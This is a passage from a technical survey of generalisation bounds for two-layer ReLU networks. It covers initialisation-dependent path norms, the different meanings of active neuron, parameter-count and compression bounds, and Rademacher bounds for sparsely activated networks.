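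test error ≤ margin error at γ + Õ( √c ‖V‖_F (ΔR + A)/(γ√n) + √(m/n) ).

Here V is the matrix of outgoing weights, Δ = ‖W − W⁰‖_F, A = √(Σ_j a_j²), and Õ hides constants and logarithms. (The version with explicit constants, in the appendix, prints √n where the denominator should have n. As printed, its main term would not shrink with more data.)

With its constants, the extra term is at least 3√(5m/n), which exceeds 1 when m is greater than n/45, or about 1,100 neurons for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Neyshabur and colleagues reported that this term stayed below the main one at the widths they studied, but the main term was far too large to give a useful bound. They suspected that the extra term was an artefact of the proof.

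Their partial remedy replaces each Frobenius norm with roughly √m times the largest value for any single neuron, which reduces the √m in the extra term to a logarithm. This increases the distance only slightly if all neurons have moved about equally far, but by a factor of order √m if only one has moved.

### Why homogeneity no longer helps

The path-norm proof avoided the 2m-number problem by moving each neuron's length outside the ReLU, which left only unit directions to compare. This doesn't work from a nonzero start, because the function to control is the change max(0, w_j·x) − max(0, w_j⁰·x), which is not proportional to w_j − w_j⁰. For example, if w_j⁰·x = 1, lowering w_j·x by 0.5, 1 and 2 changes the neuron's output by −0.5, −1 and −1. Doubling the move from 1 to 2 has no further effect, so ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖ cannot be factored out. The neurons are also no longer interchangeable, since each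 has its own starting point.

Distance from the starting weights can also change when the network's function does not. If a neuron's weights have not moved, multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function the same but puts the incoming weights 9‖w_j⁰‖ from their starting values.

### Two other routes

Daniely and Granot (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks via Approximate Description Length*, bound the generalisation gap by counting the bits needed to describe functions approximately. If b bits are enough to describe any function in a class up to random noise with mean zero and variance at most 1, then b/ε² examples, up to logarithms, keep the gap below ε for the whole class. Such a description of a matrix takes a number of bits roughly proportional to its squared Frobenius norm. The starting matrix is fixed in advance, so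 describing it takes no bits.

For networks of fixed depth, let N be the larger of the input dimension and the width. If the inputs have length at most √N and the spectral norms are bounded, the gap is at most about Δ√(N/n), where Δ now limits how far each layer's weights move. A layer with N inputs and N neurons has N² weights, so this bound improves on counting weights whenever Δ² is much smaller than N. The theorem covers smooth activations, such as the sigmoid and the smoothed ReLU ln(1 + e^z), but the nearly matching lower bound in the same paper is for the ordinary ReLU.

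*On the Sample Complexity of Two-Layer Networks* (2022), a follow-up by the same pair, removed the smoothness condition for two-layer networks. Lei and Xie quote its bound on the gap as order ‖v‖(‖W⁰‖ + Δ)R/√n up to logarithms, where ‖W⁰‖ is the spectral norm. The bound holds for any activation with slope at most 1, including the ReLU. It showed that the √(m/n) term was avoidable, but its constants and logarithms are hard to track, which makes it difficult to evaluate for an actual network.

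Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, removed the remaining logarithms of the width and input dimension, but again only for smooth activations. Their bound grows with μ, the largest rate at which the activation's slope changes, which is infinite for the ReLU. Approximating the ReLU with a smooth function does not solve this, because μ then grows with the width m. The function ln(1 + e^{rz})/r differs from the ReLU by at most (ln 2)/r, so the error over the whole network can reach √m·‖v‖(ln 2)/r. To keep this error small, r must grow like √m, and so must μ = r/4.

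The same paper shows that a nonzero start can be harmful. For a single linear function w·x, shifting the ball of allowed weights from 0 to w⁰ does not change the complexity. The shift does matter for functions f(Wx), where f is a fixed function with slope at most 1 that can combine all the neurons at once. If W⁰ = 0, limiting ‖W‖_F gives a finite bound on the number of examples needed, exponential in ‖W‖_F²/ε², whatever the width and dimension. With a nonzero start, no such bound exists, because these functions can shatter any number of points with clearance ε, given enough neurons and dimensions, even if Δ ≤ 1 and the spectral norm of W⁰ is only 2√2·ε. In the construction, W⁰x_i encodes the index i, W − W⁰ encodes the entire list of labels, and f returns the i-th label. Two-layer networks avoid this problem because they apply the activation to each neuron separately.

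### The path norm from initialisation

All of these bounds use the Frobenius distance Δ. Lei and Xie, in April 2026, replaced it with the path norm from initialisation,

κ₀ = Σ_j |v_j| ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖.

As with the ordinary path norm, κ₀ ≤ ‖v‖Δ, and the two can differ by a factor of √m. The one-neuron example also works here if every outgoing weight is 1/√m and only the first neuron moves. With 10,000 neurons and Δ = 5, κ₀ is 0.05 and ‖v‖Δ is 5. If every neuron moves by Δ/√m instead, both are 5. Gradient descent pushes κ₀ and ‖v‖Δ towards equality because the gradient for w_j contains v_j as a factor, so neurons with larger outgoing weights tend to move further.

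Take all ReLU networks with one output, ‖v‖ ≤ B and ‖W − W⁰‖_F ≤ Δ, and let κ₀ now stand for the largest path norm from initialisation in this class. Let A₊ be the root mean square length, over the training inputs, of the hidden layer's output at the start. Theorem 1 of Lei and Xie then gives

R_S(F) ≤ B·A₊/√n + κ₀R (2 + √5 + c_m)/√n,

where c_m grows like √(ln m). The proof separates off the starting outputs, as in the neuron-by-neuron argument, which accounts for the first term. It then treats the changes since the start in two groups, according to whether a neuron has moved more or less than a threshold a.

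The proof applies Cauchy–Schwarz across the neurons that moved at most a, which bounds their total contribution by √(5m)·aBR/√n. Choosing a = κ₀/(B√m) makes this bound √5·κ₀R/√n.

For the neurons that moved further, it multiplies and divides each change by the distance moved. The sum is then at most κ₀ times the largest value, over all neurons and all distances above a, of

|Σ_i σ_i (max(0, w_j·x_i) − max(0, w_j⁰·x_i))| / ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖.

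This is again a search for the best single neuron, but now the distance sits in the denominator and varies. The remedy is peeling, which sorts the distances into shells from a to 2a, from 2a to 4a, and so on up to Δ. Within a shell, replacing the denominator with its smallest value costs at most a factor of 2, and contraction then bounds the shell's complexity by 2R/√n. (Shells shrinking towards zero would never end, so the neurons that barely moved need the separate argument.)

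The last step is to take the maximum over all neurons, shells and signs. The maximum over N families adds a term of order √(ln N), and the width enters through this term. With 262,144 neurons, 10 shells each and two signs, there are about 5.2 million families, but the logarithm is only 15.5. c_m rises from about 7.8 at width 64 to 11.5 at width 262,144.

The proof needs a grid over only three numbers, ‖v‖, Δ and κ₀, to cover a trained network, so the √(m/n) term disappears. But the factor multiplying κ₀R/√n is between 12 and 16 at these widths, compared with 2 for the ordinary path norm, so κ₀ has to be six to eight times smaller than κ before there is any gain.

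The table compares the bounds for one output and a margin of 1, omitting constants and logarithms. S₀ is the spectral norm of W⁰, and N is the larger of m and d.

| Bound | Activation | Order of the gap | Explicit dependence on width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | ReLU | (‖v‖(S₀ + Δ)R + √m)/√n | √m |
| Daniely and Granot | smooth | Δ√(N/n), inputs up to length √N | √m once m > d |
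| *On the Sample Complexity of Two-Layer Networks* | slope at most 1 | ‖v‖(S₀ + Δ)R/√n | logarithmic |
| Magen and Shamir | smooth | (1 + ‖v‖R(S₀ + Δ(1 + S₀R)))/√n | none |
| Lei and Xie | slope at most 1 | (‖v‖A₊ + κ₀R)/√n | √(ln m) |

### How tight the result is

Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound for the same class of ReLU networks. If r₀ is the length of the shortest starting vector w_j⁰, all inputs have length R, and Δ ≥ r₀, then

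R_S(F) ≥ B(Δ − r₀)R/(4√2·√n) + B·A₊/(2√2·√n).

For the first part, they set every outgoing weight to zero except that of the neuron whose starting weight vector is shortest. That neuron can reach any weight vector of length up to Δ − r₀, so the class contains single neurons with weight vectors up to that length. For the second part, they keep the hidden weights at their starting values and vary only v. The theorem does not apply if the neurons' total movement is less than r₀.

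The paper's abstract says the two bounds match up to a constant factor, while its conclusion says up to a logarithmic factor. The logarithmic claim is the safe one, though the constant-factor claim holds for some data. The factor c_m multiplies R only in the worst case, when the inputs all lie along one line. In general it multiplies a smaller quantity, the square root of the largest part of the inputs' mean squared length that lies along any one direction. If no direction holds more than about 1/ln m of the total, the logarithm can be absorbed into the constant. Images with nonnegative pixels usually don't meet this condition, because they share a large common component. The logarithm may still be an artefact, because it is also unnecessary when all n inputs are identical. In that case the network's changes since the start contribute at most κ₀R/√n. Even without the logarithm, the constants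 in the two bounds differ by a factor of about 24.

The lower bound also applies only to a class defined by Frobenius limits. The largest κ₀ in that class is exactly BΔ, which neurons reach by all moving equally far. The theorem therefore shows that the Frobenius form of the bound is nearly tight, but it does not cover networks whose κ₀ is much smaller than BΔ. A small change to the construction covers them. With a separate limit κ₀ < BΔ, the one moving neuron gets the outgoing weight κ₀/Δ. Its path norm from initialisation then stays within κ₀, and the complexity is at least of order κ₀R/√n, provided that Δ is at least 2r₀.

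### What the start still costs

The term ‖v‖A₊ must remain however little the hidden layer moves, because the output layer can still choose any combination of the m starting features. Lei and Xie state that this term does not grow with width under Kaiming initialisation. That is true if the entries of w_j are drawn with variance 2/m, for which A₊ is about R. With the more common variance of 2/d, A₊ is about R√(m/d).

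In the example at the start of this section, A₊ is about 16 and ‖v‖ about √2, so the term adds about 0.45 to the margin bound before training, compared with 33 for the ordinary path norm. Measuring from the starting values therefore reduces the contribution by a factor of about 2.3√d, where d is the input dimension, or 72 here. The factor is the same for both versions of the initialisation, and with variance 2/d the bound still grows like √m.

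After long training with weight decay, when few neurons are left, the ordinary path norm may well give the smaller bound, because a neuron whose outgoing weight has shrunk to zero adds nothing to κ, but its starting output still counts in A₊. We don't have to choose between the bounds in advance. If we prove each with failure probability δ/2, we can use the smaller one, and the square-root term at n = 10,000 rises only from 0.041 to 0.044.

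## What counts as an active neuron, and when does a count improve on a norm?

The path-norm bound holds for any number of neurons, and the bounds based on distance from the starting weights depend on the width m only through a logarithm. Other work tries to bound the generalisation gap by counting neurons. There, "active" and "sparse" can refer to four different counts, and a network can score high on one and low on another.

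### Four counts on one network

A retained neuron has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights. *Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2025) calls these neurons active and counts them in networks with one input coordinate. Other papers call a neuron active when its ReLU output is positive, either on at least one training input or on one given input. A fourth count includes the neurons whose on/off state on some training input differs before and after training.

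Suppose a network has five neurons and two training inputs, A = (1, 0) with label +1 and B = (0, 1) with label −1. A neuron with weight vector w is active on A when the first entry of w is positive, and on B when the second entry is positive.

| Neuron | w at the start | w after training | v after training | Active on A after training | Active on B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 0 | yes | yes |
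| 2 | (3, −3) | (4, −3) | 1 | yes | no |
| 3 | (−3, 3) | (−3, 4) | −1 | no | yes |
| 4 | (−3, −4) | (−3, −4) | 1 | no | no |
| 5 | (1, −3) | (−4, −3) | 1 | no | no |

Four neurons are retained (2 to 5), and three are active on at least one training input (1 to 3). Two are active on A and two on B. Only neuron 5, which was active on A at the start, has changed state.

Neuron 1 is active on both training inputs but has no effect on the output. Neurons 4 and 5 are silent on the training data but still affect the output on some new inputs. On (−1, 0) the network outputs −3 + 3 + 4 = 4, but without those two neurons it would output −3, reversing the prediction. Deleting a retained neuron leaves the function unchanged only if the neuron is silent on every allowed input. Awasthi, Dikkala and colleagues call such neurons dead in *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (2024). Neurons 4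 and 5 would be dead if all input coordinates were nonnegative, as pixel values are.

A network can have very few neurons active on each input and still need all of them. In an example from Awasthi and colleagues, the input consists of b address bits and 2^b data bits, and the network has to output the data bit at the given address. One neuron per address is enough, and only the one for the given address can be active. With b = 10, the network has 1,024 neurons and at most one is active on any input, but deleting any of them changes the function.

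The example depends on biases and on inputs that are strings of bits. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks*, show that if the network has no biases and its inputs can be any point in a ball around zero, a limit of k active neurons per input allows at most 2k neurons with nonzero weights w_j. This is because some input x is not at right angles to any nonzero w_j, so each such neuron is active on either x or −x, and at most k are active on each.

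The number of neurons that change state matters in proofs about wide networks whose weights barely move. On an input x of length 1, neuron j can change state only if its weights move from w_j⁰ by at least |w_j⁰·x|. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) bounds the share of neurons that start this close to switching. For m = n = 10,000, starting weights with standard Gaussian entries, and neurons that each move by at most 0.05, the bound implies that, with 95% probability, at most 6.5% of neurons can change state on any one training input. The other counts can be much larger, since all 10,000 neurons may be retained and about half of them are active on each input.

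### A count says little without sizes

A thousand neurons, each with an incoming weight vector of length 1 and an outgoing weight of 1/1000, have a path norm of κ = 1, while a single neuron with an incoming weight vector of length 1 and an outgoing weight of 10 has κ = 10. At n = 10,000 and R = γ = 1, the leading term 4κR/(γ√n) is 0.04 for the thousand neurons and 0.4 for the single neuron.

The same function can also have different neuron counts. If the thousand neurons all point in the same direction, a single neuron with an outgoing weight of 1 computes the same function. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, avoid this ambiguity by counting distinct directions, a number they call the effective width.

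Networks that fit the same data exactly with the same norm can also have very different numbers of active neurons. Nakhleh and Nowak study networks with one input coordinate, biases and a free straight-line term, where the path norm, without the biases, is the sum of the absolute changes in slope. The function x + 4 max(0, x − 1.5) passes through (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) with one neuron and path norm 4. A thousand neurons that each increase the slope by 0.004, at points spread evenly between 1 and 2, fit the same data with the same path norm. No such network can fit the data with a smaller path norm, since the slope has to rise from at most 1 to at least 5.

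Fitting the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 1) requires two neurons, one where the function starts to rise and one where it stops. If the rise takes up the whole interval from 1 to 2, the path norm is 2. If it takes up only a hundredth of that interval, the path norm is 200, still with two neurons. When the input has one coordinate, there is always a network that fits the data with both the fewest neurons and the smallest path norm. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that minimising Σ_j |v_j w_j|^p over networks that fit the data gives such a network if p is positive but small enough.

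### From a count to the path norm

A count of retained neurons gives a bound once we also limit each neuron's size. Suppose that s neurons are retained and that |v_j|‖w_j‖ ≤ W for each of them. All other neurons add zero to the path norm, so

κ = Σ_j |v_j| ‖w_j‖ ≤ sW,

and the path-norm bound gives

R_S(F) ≤ 2sWR/√n.

The choice of which s of the m neurons to retain does not matter, because the path-norm class contains all the resulting networks. Li and colleagues add up the complexities of the separate neurons to get a version with biases, 2s(WR + B)/√n, where B bounds each |v_j b_j|. This bound does not depend on how many neurons are active on each input. A limit on that number can replace part of the factor s, as the next section explains.

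If we know a trained network's weights, counting neurons does not improve this bound, because κ is never larger than sW. They are equal only if every retained neuron has the same product W. If one neuron has product 10 and 99 others have product 0.01, then κ is about 11, while sW is 1,000. The bound with sW is useful mainly when we know the number of neurons and a limit on each neuron's product, but not the weights.

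### Counting parameters instead

The other approach ignores the sizes of the weights and counts the ways a network with s neurons can label n inputs.

1. Move |v_j| inside the ReLU, replacing w_j with |v_j|w_j. The network is then described by s vectors, which contain sd numbers in all, and s signs. There are 2^s choices of signs.
2. Count the on/off patterns. Each neuron splits the n inputs with a plane through the origin. The VC dimension of such splits is d, so by Sauer's lemma there are at most (en/d)^d of them if n ≥ d. For s neurons there are at most (en/d)^(sd) combinations.
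3. Fix the signs and the on/off patterns. The output on each training input is then a linear function of the sd numbers. By the same lemma, the signs of the n outputs can form at most (en/(sd))^(sd) labellings if n ≥ sd.

The number N of possible labellings therefore satisfies

ln N ≤ s ln 2 + sd [ln(en/d) + ln(en/(sd))].

Massart's lemma limits the Rademacher complexity of a finite set of vectors by the logarithm of their number. For losses of 0 and 1 it gives at most √(ln N/(2n)). Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

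test error ≤ training error + √(2 ln N / n) + 3 √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

Up to logarithms, the gap is of order √(sd/n). This bound contains the plain training error, so it needs no margin.

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, prove a similar count that also covers biases and networks with more layers. For n = 10,000, d = 10 and s = 5, the middle term is 0.43 with their count and 0.38 with the version above. They also prove that the VC dimension of a two-layer network is at most of order sd ln s, so the logarithm need not grow with n.

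Some bounds add a charge for choosing which s of the m neurons to keep. There are at most (em/s)^s choices, so the charge adds s ln(em/s) to ln N, and the gap becomes of order

√((sd + s ln(em/s)) / n)

up to logarithms. If all the weights of the kept neurons are free, this charge is unnecessary. The class of all networks with s neurons already contains every pruned network, whichever neurons survive. It is also small. For m = 10,000, s = 100 and d = 784, the charge is about 560, while sd is 78,400.

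The charge does matter when the hidden neurons stay at their random starting weights and training only selects s of them and sets their outgoing weights. The neurons are then not interchangeable, but the incoming weights no longer count as parameters, so the input dimension d drops out:

ln N ≤ s ln(em/s) + s ln(en/s).

With m = n = 10,000 and s = 100, the middle term is 0.47. If the incoming weights were free and d were 784, there would be more weights than examples, and the bound would be vacuous.

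### When each bound is smaller

The table compares the leading term of the path-norm bound, 4κR/(γ√n), with √(2 ln N/n), for R = γ = 1. The path-norm bound also includes the margin error at γ, which is at least as large as the training error in the other bound.

| n | d | s | κ | Path-norm term | Parameter-count term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
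| 10,000 | 784 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 2.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The parameter count gives the smaller term when κR/γ exceeds √(ln N/8), which is about 9.4 in the first two rows. Up to logarithmic factors, this threshold grows like √(sd), so the parameter count is more useful when inputs are low-dimensional or weights are large relative to the margin. For images with hundreds of pixels, the path norm usually gives the smaller term unless the margin is very small.

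In the last two rows, every neuron has |v_j|‖w_j‖ = 1. The path-norm term then grows in proportion to s, while the parameter-count term grows roughly like √s. So when the neurons are of equal size, the path norm gives the better bound for few neurons and the parameter count for many, provided that n is large enough for either bound to be useful.

A small path norm also implies that few neurons would be enough on the training data. Draw s neurons at random, choosing neuron j with probability |v_j|‖w_j‖/κ, and average the functions ±κ max(0, u_j·x), where u_j = w_j/‖w_j‖ and the sign is that of v_j. On each input, the average has mean f(x), and each term lies between −κR and κR. By Hoeffding's inequality, some draw comes within γ of f on all n training inputs once

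s > 2(κR/γ)² ln(2n).

For κR/γ = 7 and n = 10,000, the smaller network has 971 neurons, however many the original has. But counting its parameters bounds the generalisation gap only to order (κR/γ)√(d/n), up to logarithms, which is worse than the path-norm bound by a factor of about √d.

### What deleting neurons can and cannot improve

Neurons with v_j = 0 or w_j = 0 add nothing to the path norm, so deleting them cannot improve the path-norm bound. Deleting them can only improve bounds that depend on them in some other way, for example through the width or the Frobenius norm.

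Deleting neurons with small nonzero weights does lower κ, but the resulting bound applies to the pruned network. Let ε be the total path norm of the deleted neurons. The output then changes by at most εR on every allowed input. The original network errs only where the pruned network's margin is at most εR, and an example with margin γ in the original keeps a margin of at least γ − εR after pruning. The ramp loss must therefore fall from 1 to 0 over an interval of length γ − 2εR, and the leading term for the original network becomes

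4(κ − ε)R / ((γ − 2εR)√n).

This is smaller than 4κR/(γ√n) only if γ > 2κR. No margin can exceed κR, so this pruning argument never improves the path-norm guarantee for the original network.

Deleting neurons with small path norm can improve the parameter-count bound. If the deleted neurons have total path norm ε and s neurons remain, the original network's test error is at most its margin error at 2εR plus the parameter-count terms for s neurons, with the threshold εR acting as one extra parameter. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and d = 10, with a path norm of 20 in five neurons and a total of 0.1 in the other 995. With n = 10,000 and R = 1, counting the parameters of all 1,000 neurons gives a vacuous bound, and the path-norm term at γ = 1 is 0.80. After we delete the 995 small neurons, the parameter-count term is 0.38, and the bound on the original network's test error is its margin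 error at 0.2, plus 0.38, plus the usual confidence term of 0.041.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, turn this idea into a general method. Suppose some network g has q parameters with r possible values each, and its outputs are within γ of those of the trained network f on every training input. There are only r^q such networks, so the bound for finite classes gives

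test error of g ≤ margin error of f at γ + O(√(q ln r / n)).

The description of g may also use random numbers fixed before anyone sees the data, such as the initial weights. We then compress only the change from those weights, for the same reason that norm bounds measure distance from initialisation.

The guarantee is for g, and Arora and colleagues point out that it extends to f only if f and g are close on every input, not just the training inputs. In the five-neuron network above, deleting neurons 4 and 5 leaves the outputs on the training inputs A and B unchanged, but the original and compressed networks make opposite predictions on (−1, 0).

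*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) uses off-the-shelf compression methods to obtain non-vacuous bounds for modern convolutional networks, but these bounds too are for the compressed networks. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) gives a framework that extends the bounds of Arora and colleagues to the original network.

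## How much does it help if each input activates only a few neurons?

The neuron-by-neuron bound from the previous section, 2m(WR + B)/√n for m neurons, counts every neuron as if it were active on all n training examples. But in trained networks, each input often activates only a small fraction of the neurons. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, that fraction is often as low as 3% of a hidden layer, and different inputs activate different neurons. Motivated by these measurements, Awasthi and colleagues asked whether such networks need fewer training examples.

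### The class and the conjecture

Fix a set of allowed inputs before seeing any data, none of them longer than R. The class contains every network

f(x) = Σ_j v_j max(0, w_j·x − b_j)

with m neurons that meets these conditions:

- the largest |v_j| times the largest ‖w_j‖ is at most W;
- the largest |v_j| times the largest |b_j| is at most B;
- on each allowed input, at most k neurons are active.

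Moving |v_j| inside the ReLU makes every outgoing weight +1 or −1, with ‖w_j‖ ≤ W and |b_j| ≤ B. The proofs below use this form.

Omitting constants, Awasthi and colleagues proved that

R_S(F) ≤ (WR + B) √(mkd · ln(kn(R + B)) / n).

The proof counts the sets of examples on which a neuron can be active. There are at most about n^d of them, as in the previous section's parameter count, and making an estimate hold for all of them at once introduces a factor of about √(d ln n).

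The bound grows like √m instead of m, but it now depends on the input dimension d. Even without the logarithm, it improves on the neuron-by-neuron bound only when m > kd. For images of 784 pixels and k = 128, that means more than 100,000 neurons. Awasthi and colleagues suspected that the factor √d came from their proof, and conjectured that

R_S(F) ≤ (WR + B) √(mk/n).

In September 2026, Li and colleagues removed the dimension at the cost of a logarithm. They proved that, for some constant C and every sample of allowed inputs,

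R_S(F) ≤ C·WR·min{k, √(mk/n) · ln^1.5(2n)} + kB/√n.

### Counting active pairs

Fix the random signs σ_i. Neuron j contributes at most |N_j| to Σ_i σ_i f(x_i), where

N_j = Σ_i σ_i max(0, w_j·x_i − b_j).

Examples on which the neuron is inactive add zero. If it is active on t_j examples, N_j is a signed sum of t_j terms, each at most WR + B. For a neuron chosen without looking at the signs, such a sum typically has size at most (WR + B)√t_j. Let Q be the largest value of |N|/√t over all single neurons within the limits W and B, where t is the number of examples on which the neuron is active. Then

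Σ_i σ_i f(x_i) ≤ Σ_j |N_j| ≤ Q · Σ_j √t_j.

Now count the pairs of an example and a neuron active on it. Each example belongs to at most k pairs, so Σ_j t_j ≤ kn. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ_j √t_j ≤ √(m · Σ_j t_j) ≤ √(mkn). Dividing by n and averaging over the signs gives

R_S(F) ≤ √(mk/n) · (average of Q).

Suppose that m = 4,096, k = 128 and n = 1,000,000, so about 3% of the neurons are active on each input. There are at most 128 million pairs of an example and an active neuron, an average of 31,250 per neuron. The sum of square roots is then at most 4,096 · √31,250, or about 724,000, which it reaches when the pairs are split equally among the neurons. If every neuron were active on every example, the sum would be 4,096,000, which is √(m/k) ≈ 5.7 times larger. If the same 128 neurons were active on every example and the rest on none, it would be only 128,000.

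### A cover that keeps zeros at zero

The rest of the proof bounds the average of Q, which involves only one neuron at a time. There are infinitely many possible neurons, so the proof approximates them with a finite list, called a cover.

For the values w·x_i − b before the ReLU, a list can match every neuron to within δ on all n inputs at once. The logarithm of its length is at most

80 (WR)² ln(2n)/δ² + ln(1 + 4B/δ).

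The input dimension does not appear in this estimate because the proof uses a random Gaussian vector whose largest inner product with the n inputs averages at most R√(2 ln(2n)) in any dimension.

Applying the ReLU to these approximations would lose the sparsity. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 of a million examples and δ = 0.1. On an inactive example, the true value before the ReLU might be −0.05 and the approximation +0.03, which would make the approximate neuron active. Errors of up to 0.1 on the 999,000 inactive examples can add up to a Euclidean distance of about 100 between the true and approximate outputs.

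Li and colleagues lower every approximate value by δ before applying the ReLU. If the true value is zero or negative, the lowered one is too, so the ReLU still outputs zero. On active examples, the error grows to at most 2δ. The distance in the example is then at most 0.2 · √1,000, or about 6.3.

In general, the distance is at most 2δ√t for a neuron active on t examples. Dividing its output vector by √t reduces the distance to at most 2δ, so lists of the same length work for every t. Combining the lists for all n values of t and both signs adds only ln(2n) to the logarithm of the length.

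### Adding up the scales

A fine list is very long and a coarse one leaves a large error, so any single list is a poor compromise. Chaining instead uses a sequence of lists. It starts from the zero vector and approximates each output vector to within r = M/2, then M/4, M/8 and so on, where M = WR + B.

The step from one approximation to the next has length at most 3r. If the list at distance r has length e^H, there are at most e^(2H) such steps, and the largest of their random signed sums is at most 6r√H on average. The cover gives √H ≈ √(320 ln(2n)) · WR/r, so r cancels and each scale adds at most about 107 · WR · √ln(2n).

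The chain can stop once the remaining error, which is at most r√n, falls below M. This takes about log₂ √n steps, or 10 for a million examples. The number of steps contributes a factor of ln n and each step contributes √ln(2n), which together give the logarithm its power of 1.5.

### What the biases add

The bound so far grows with W and B at the same rate, but a large bias can have very little effect. Since w·x lies between −WR and WR, a neuron with b > WR is never active. A neuron with b < −WR is active on every allowed input, and setting its bias to −WR changes its output only by a constant. At most k neurons can be active on every allowed input, so these constants add up to at most kB in size.

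Limiting every bias to the range from −WR to WR therefore changes the network's output by a constant between −kB and kB. The class of such constants has only one number to fit to the random signs, so its complexity is at most kB/√n. This is smaller than the conjecture's bias term, B√(mk/n), by a factor of √(m/k).

### The lower bound and what remains of the conjecture

The following example shows that the width dependence is real. Let the allowed inputs be q = m/k mutually orthogonal vectors of length R, which requires d ≥ q. Divide the neurons into q groups of k, one group per input, and give every neuron in a group an incoming weight vector of length W pointing along that group's input. Exactly k neurons are then active on each input, and the network outputs +kWR or −kWR, depending on the sign of the group's outgoing weights.

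With m = 4,096 and k = 128, there are 32 groups. If the million examples fall evenly on the 32 inputs, each group fits 31,250 random signs, whose sum has an average absolute value of about 141. The complexity is then 128 · 32 · 141/1,000,000, or about 0.58 in units of WR, compared with 0.72 for √(mk/n).

Li and colleagues prove a general version for examples drawn independently, in which the complexity averages at least

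(1/(4√2)) · (WR · min{k, √(mk/n)} + kB/√n)

for suitable inputs, provided that d is at least the smaller of m/k (rounded down) and n. The bias term comes from k neurons with zero incoming weights and b = −B, which output a constant.

So the conjecture is true up to a constant and the factor ln^1.5(2n) on the weight term, and no one has proved it without that factor. Part of the logarithm enters when the proof replaces every neuron with the best one. Suppose the sample contains 1,000 copies each of 1,000 perpendicular inputs, and one neuron points along each input. The values of |N|/√t for these neurons average about 0.8·WR, but the largest value averages about 3.4·WR. A network that uses all the neurons gains only the average, while Q is at least the largest. For larger samples of this kind, Q grows like √ln n, so no proof that relies on Q can remove the logarithm completely. Li and colleagues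 suggest analysing all the neurons of a network together.

### Which inputs have to be sparse

The allowed inputs in the lower bound are isolated points, and the network could have any number of active neurons in between. If the allowed inputs fill the whole ball of radius R and the neurons have no biases, then, as the previous section explained, at most 2k neurons can have nonzero weights. Li and colleagues deduce that

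R_S(F) ≤ 4k·WR/√n,

which contains neither m nor a logarithm. They also show that this is the right order for the worst sample. In the running example, at most 256 of the 4,096 neurons do anything.

The argument needs a pair of opposite inputs, x and −x, with no nonzero w_j perpendicular to x. A symmetric set of allowed inputs does not guarantee such a pair. For example, the 32 perpendicular inputs and their negatives form a symmetric set, but most neurons output zero on both members of each pair, so the lower bound still holds.

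With biases, a similar limit holds when the allowed inputs form a polytope, the set of all weighted averages of finitely many corners. Since w·x − b is largest at a corner, any neuron that is active somewhere is active at a corner. Each corner activates at most k neurons, so the number of neurons that are ever active is at most k times the number of corners. Word frequencies, which are nonnegative and add up to 1, form a polytope with d corners, so at most kd neurons are ever active. On an interval, which has two corners, the limit is 2k. But images with d pixels, each between 0 and 1, form a cube with 2^d corners, which is too many for the limit to be useful.

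Biases bring the width dependence back when the inputs fill a ball, which has infinitely many extreme points. If a neuron has ‖w_j‖ = W and b_j = (√3/2)·WR ≈ 0.87·WR, it is active only on a cap of the ball within 30 degrees of the direction of w_j. Caps around directions at least 60 degrees apart don't overlap. So if each cap has its own group of k neurons, at most k neurons are active at any point of the ball, and the groups can again have different signs. At the centre of a cap, each neuron in its group outputs about 0.13·WR, compared with WR in the earlier construction, which lowers the constant but not the rate.

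This construction also needs far fewer dimensions, because more directions fit when they can be 60 degrees apart instead of perpendicular. Li and colleagues estimate that 1,000 groups fit into 122 dimensions. They also show that the number of dimensions must grow at least logarithmically with the number of groups to keep every group's output at a fixed fraction of the largest possible output.

| Where at most k neurons may be active | Biases | Input dimension | Worst-case complexity, up to logarithms |
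|---|---|---|---|
| A suitable finite set of inputs | none | at least m/k | WR√(mk/n) |
| The whole ball | none | any | kWR/√n |
| The whole ball | B at least 0.87·WR | at least about 16 ln(2m/k) | WR√(mk/n) + kB/√n |

The rates in the first two rows differ by a factor of √(m/k). For smaller biases, Li and colleagues prove a lower bound that shrinks in proportion to B. How the complexity changes between the last two rows is unknown. The construction needs the value 0.87, but the true threshold may be lower.

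Awasthi and colleagues studied inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, rather than inputs from the ball. They expected that Gaussian inputs would require very large biases even for k = 1. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Neural Networks with Sparse Activation Induced by Large Bias* that very wide networks initialised with such biases stay sparse throughout training.

A network belongs to the class only if each allowed input, not just each training input, activates at most k of its neurons. The step that bounds the complexity uses only the training inputs, but the margin bound needs a class that does not depend on them. Measuring activations on a sample cannot show that the limit k holds on every allowed input.

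### Does the sparse bound beat simpler ones?

The table gives the bounds for the running example, with 4,096 neurons, 128 active per input and a million examples. All values are in units of WR and apply to networks without biases.

| Bound on the complexity | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest possible output, k | 128 |
| Awasthi and colleagues, for d = 784 and R = 1, constants omitted | 88 |
| Li and colleagues, constants omitted | 40 |
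| Neuron by neuron, 2m/√n | 8.2 |
| Conjecture, √(mk/n) | 0.72 |
| Whole ball, 4k/√n | 0.51 |

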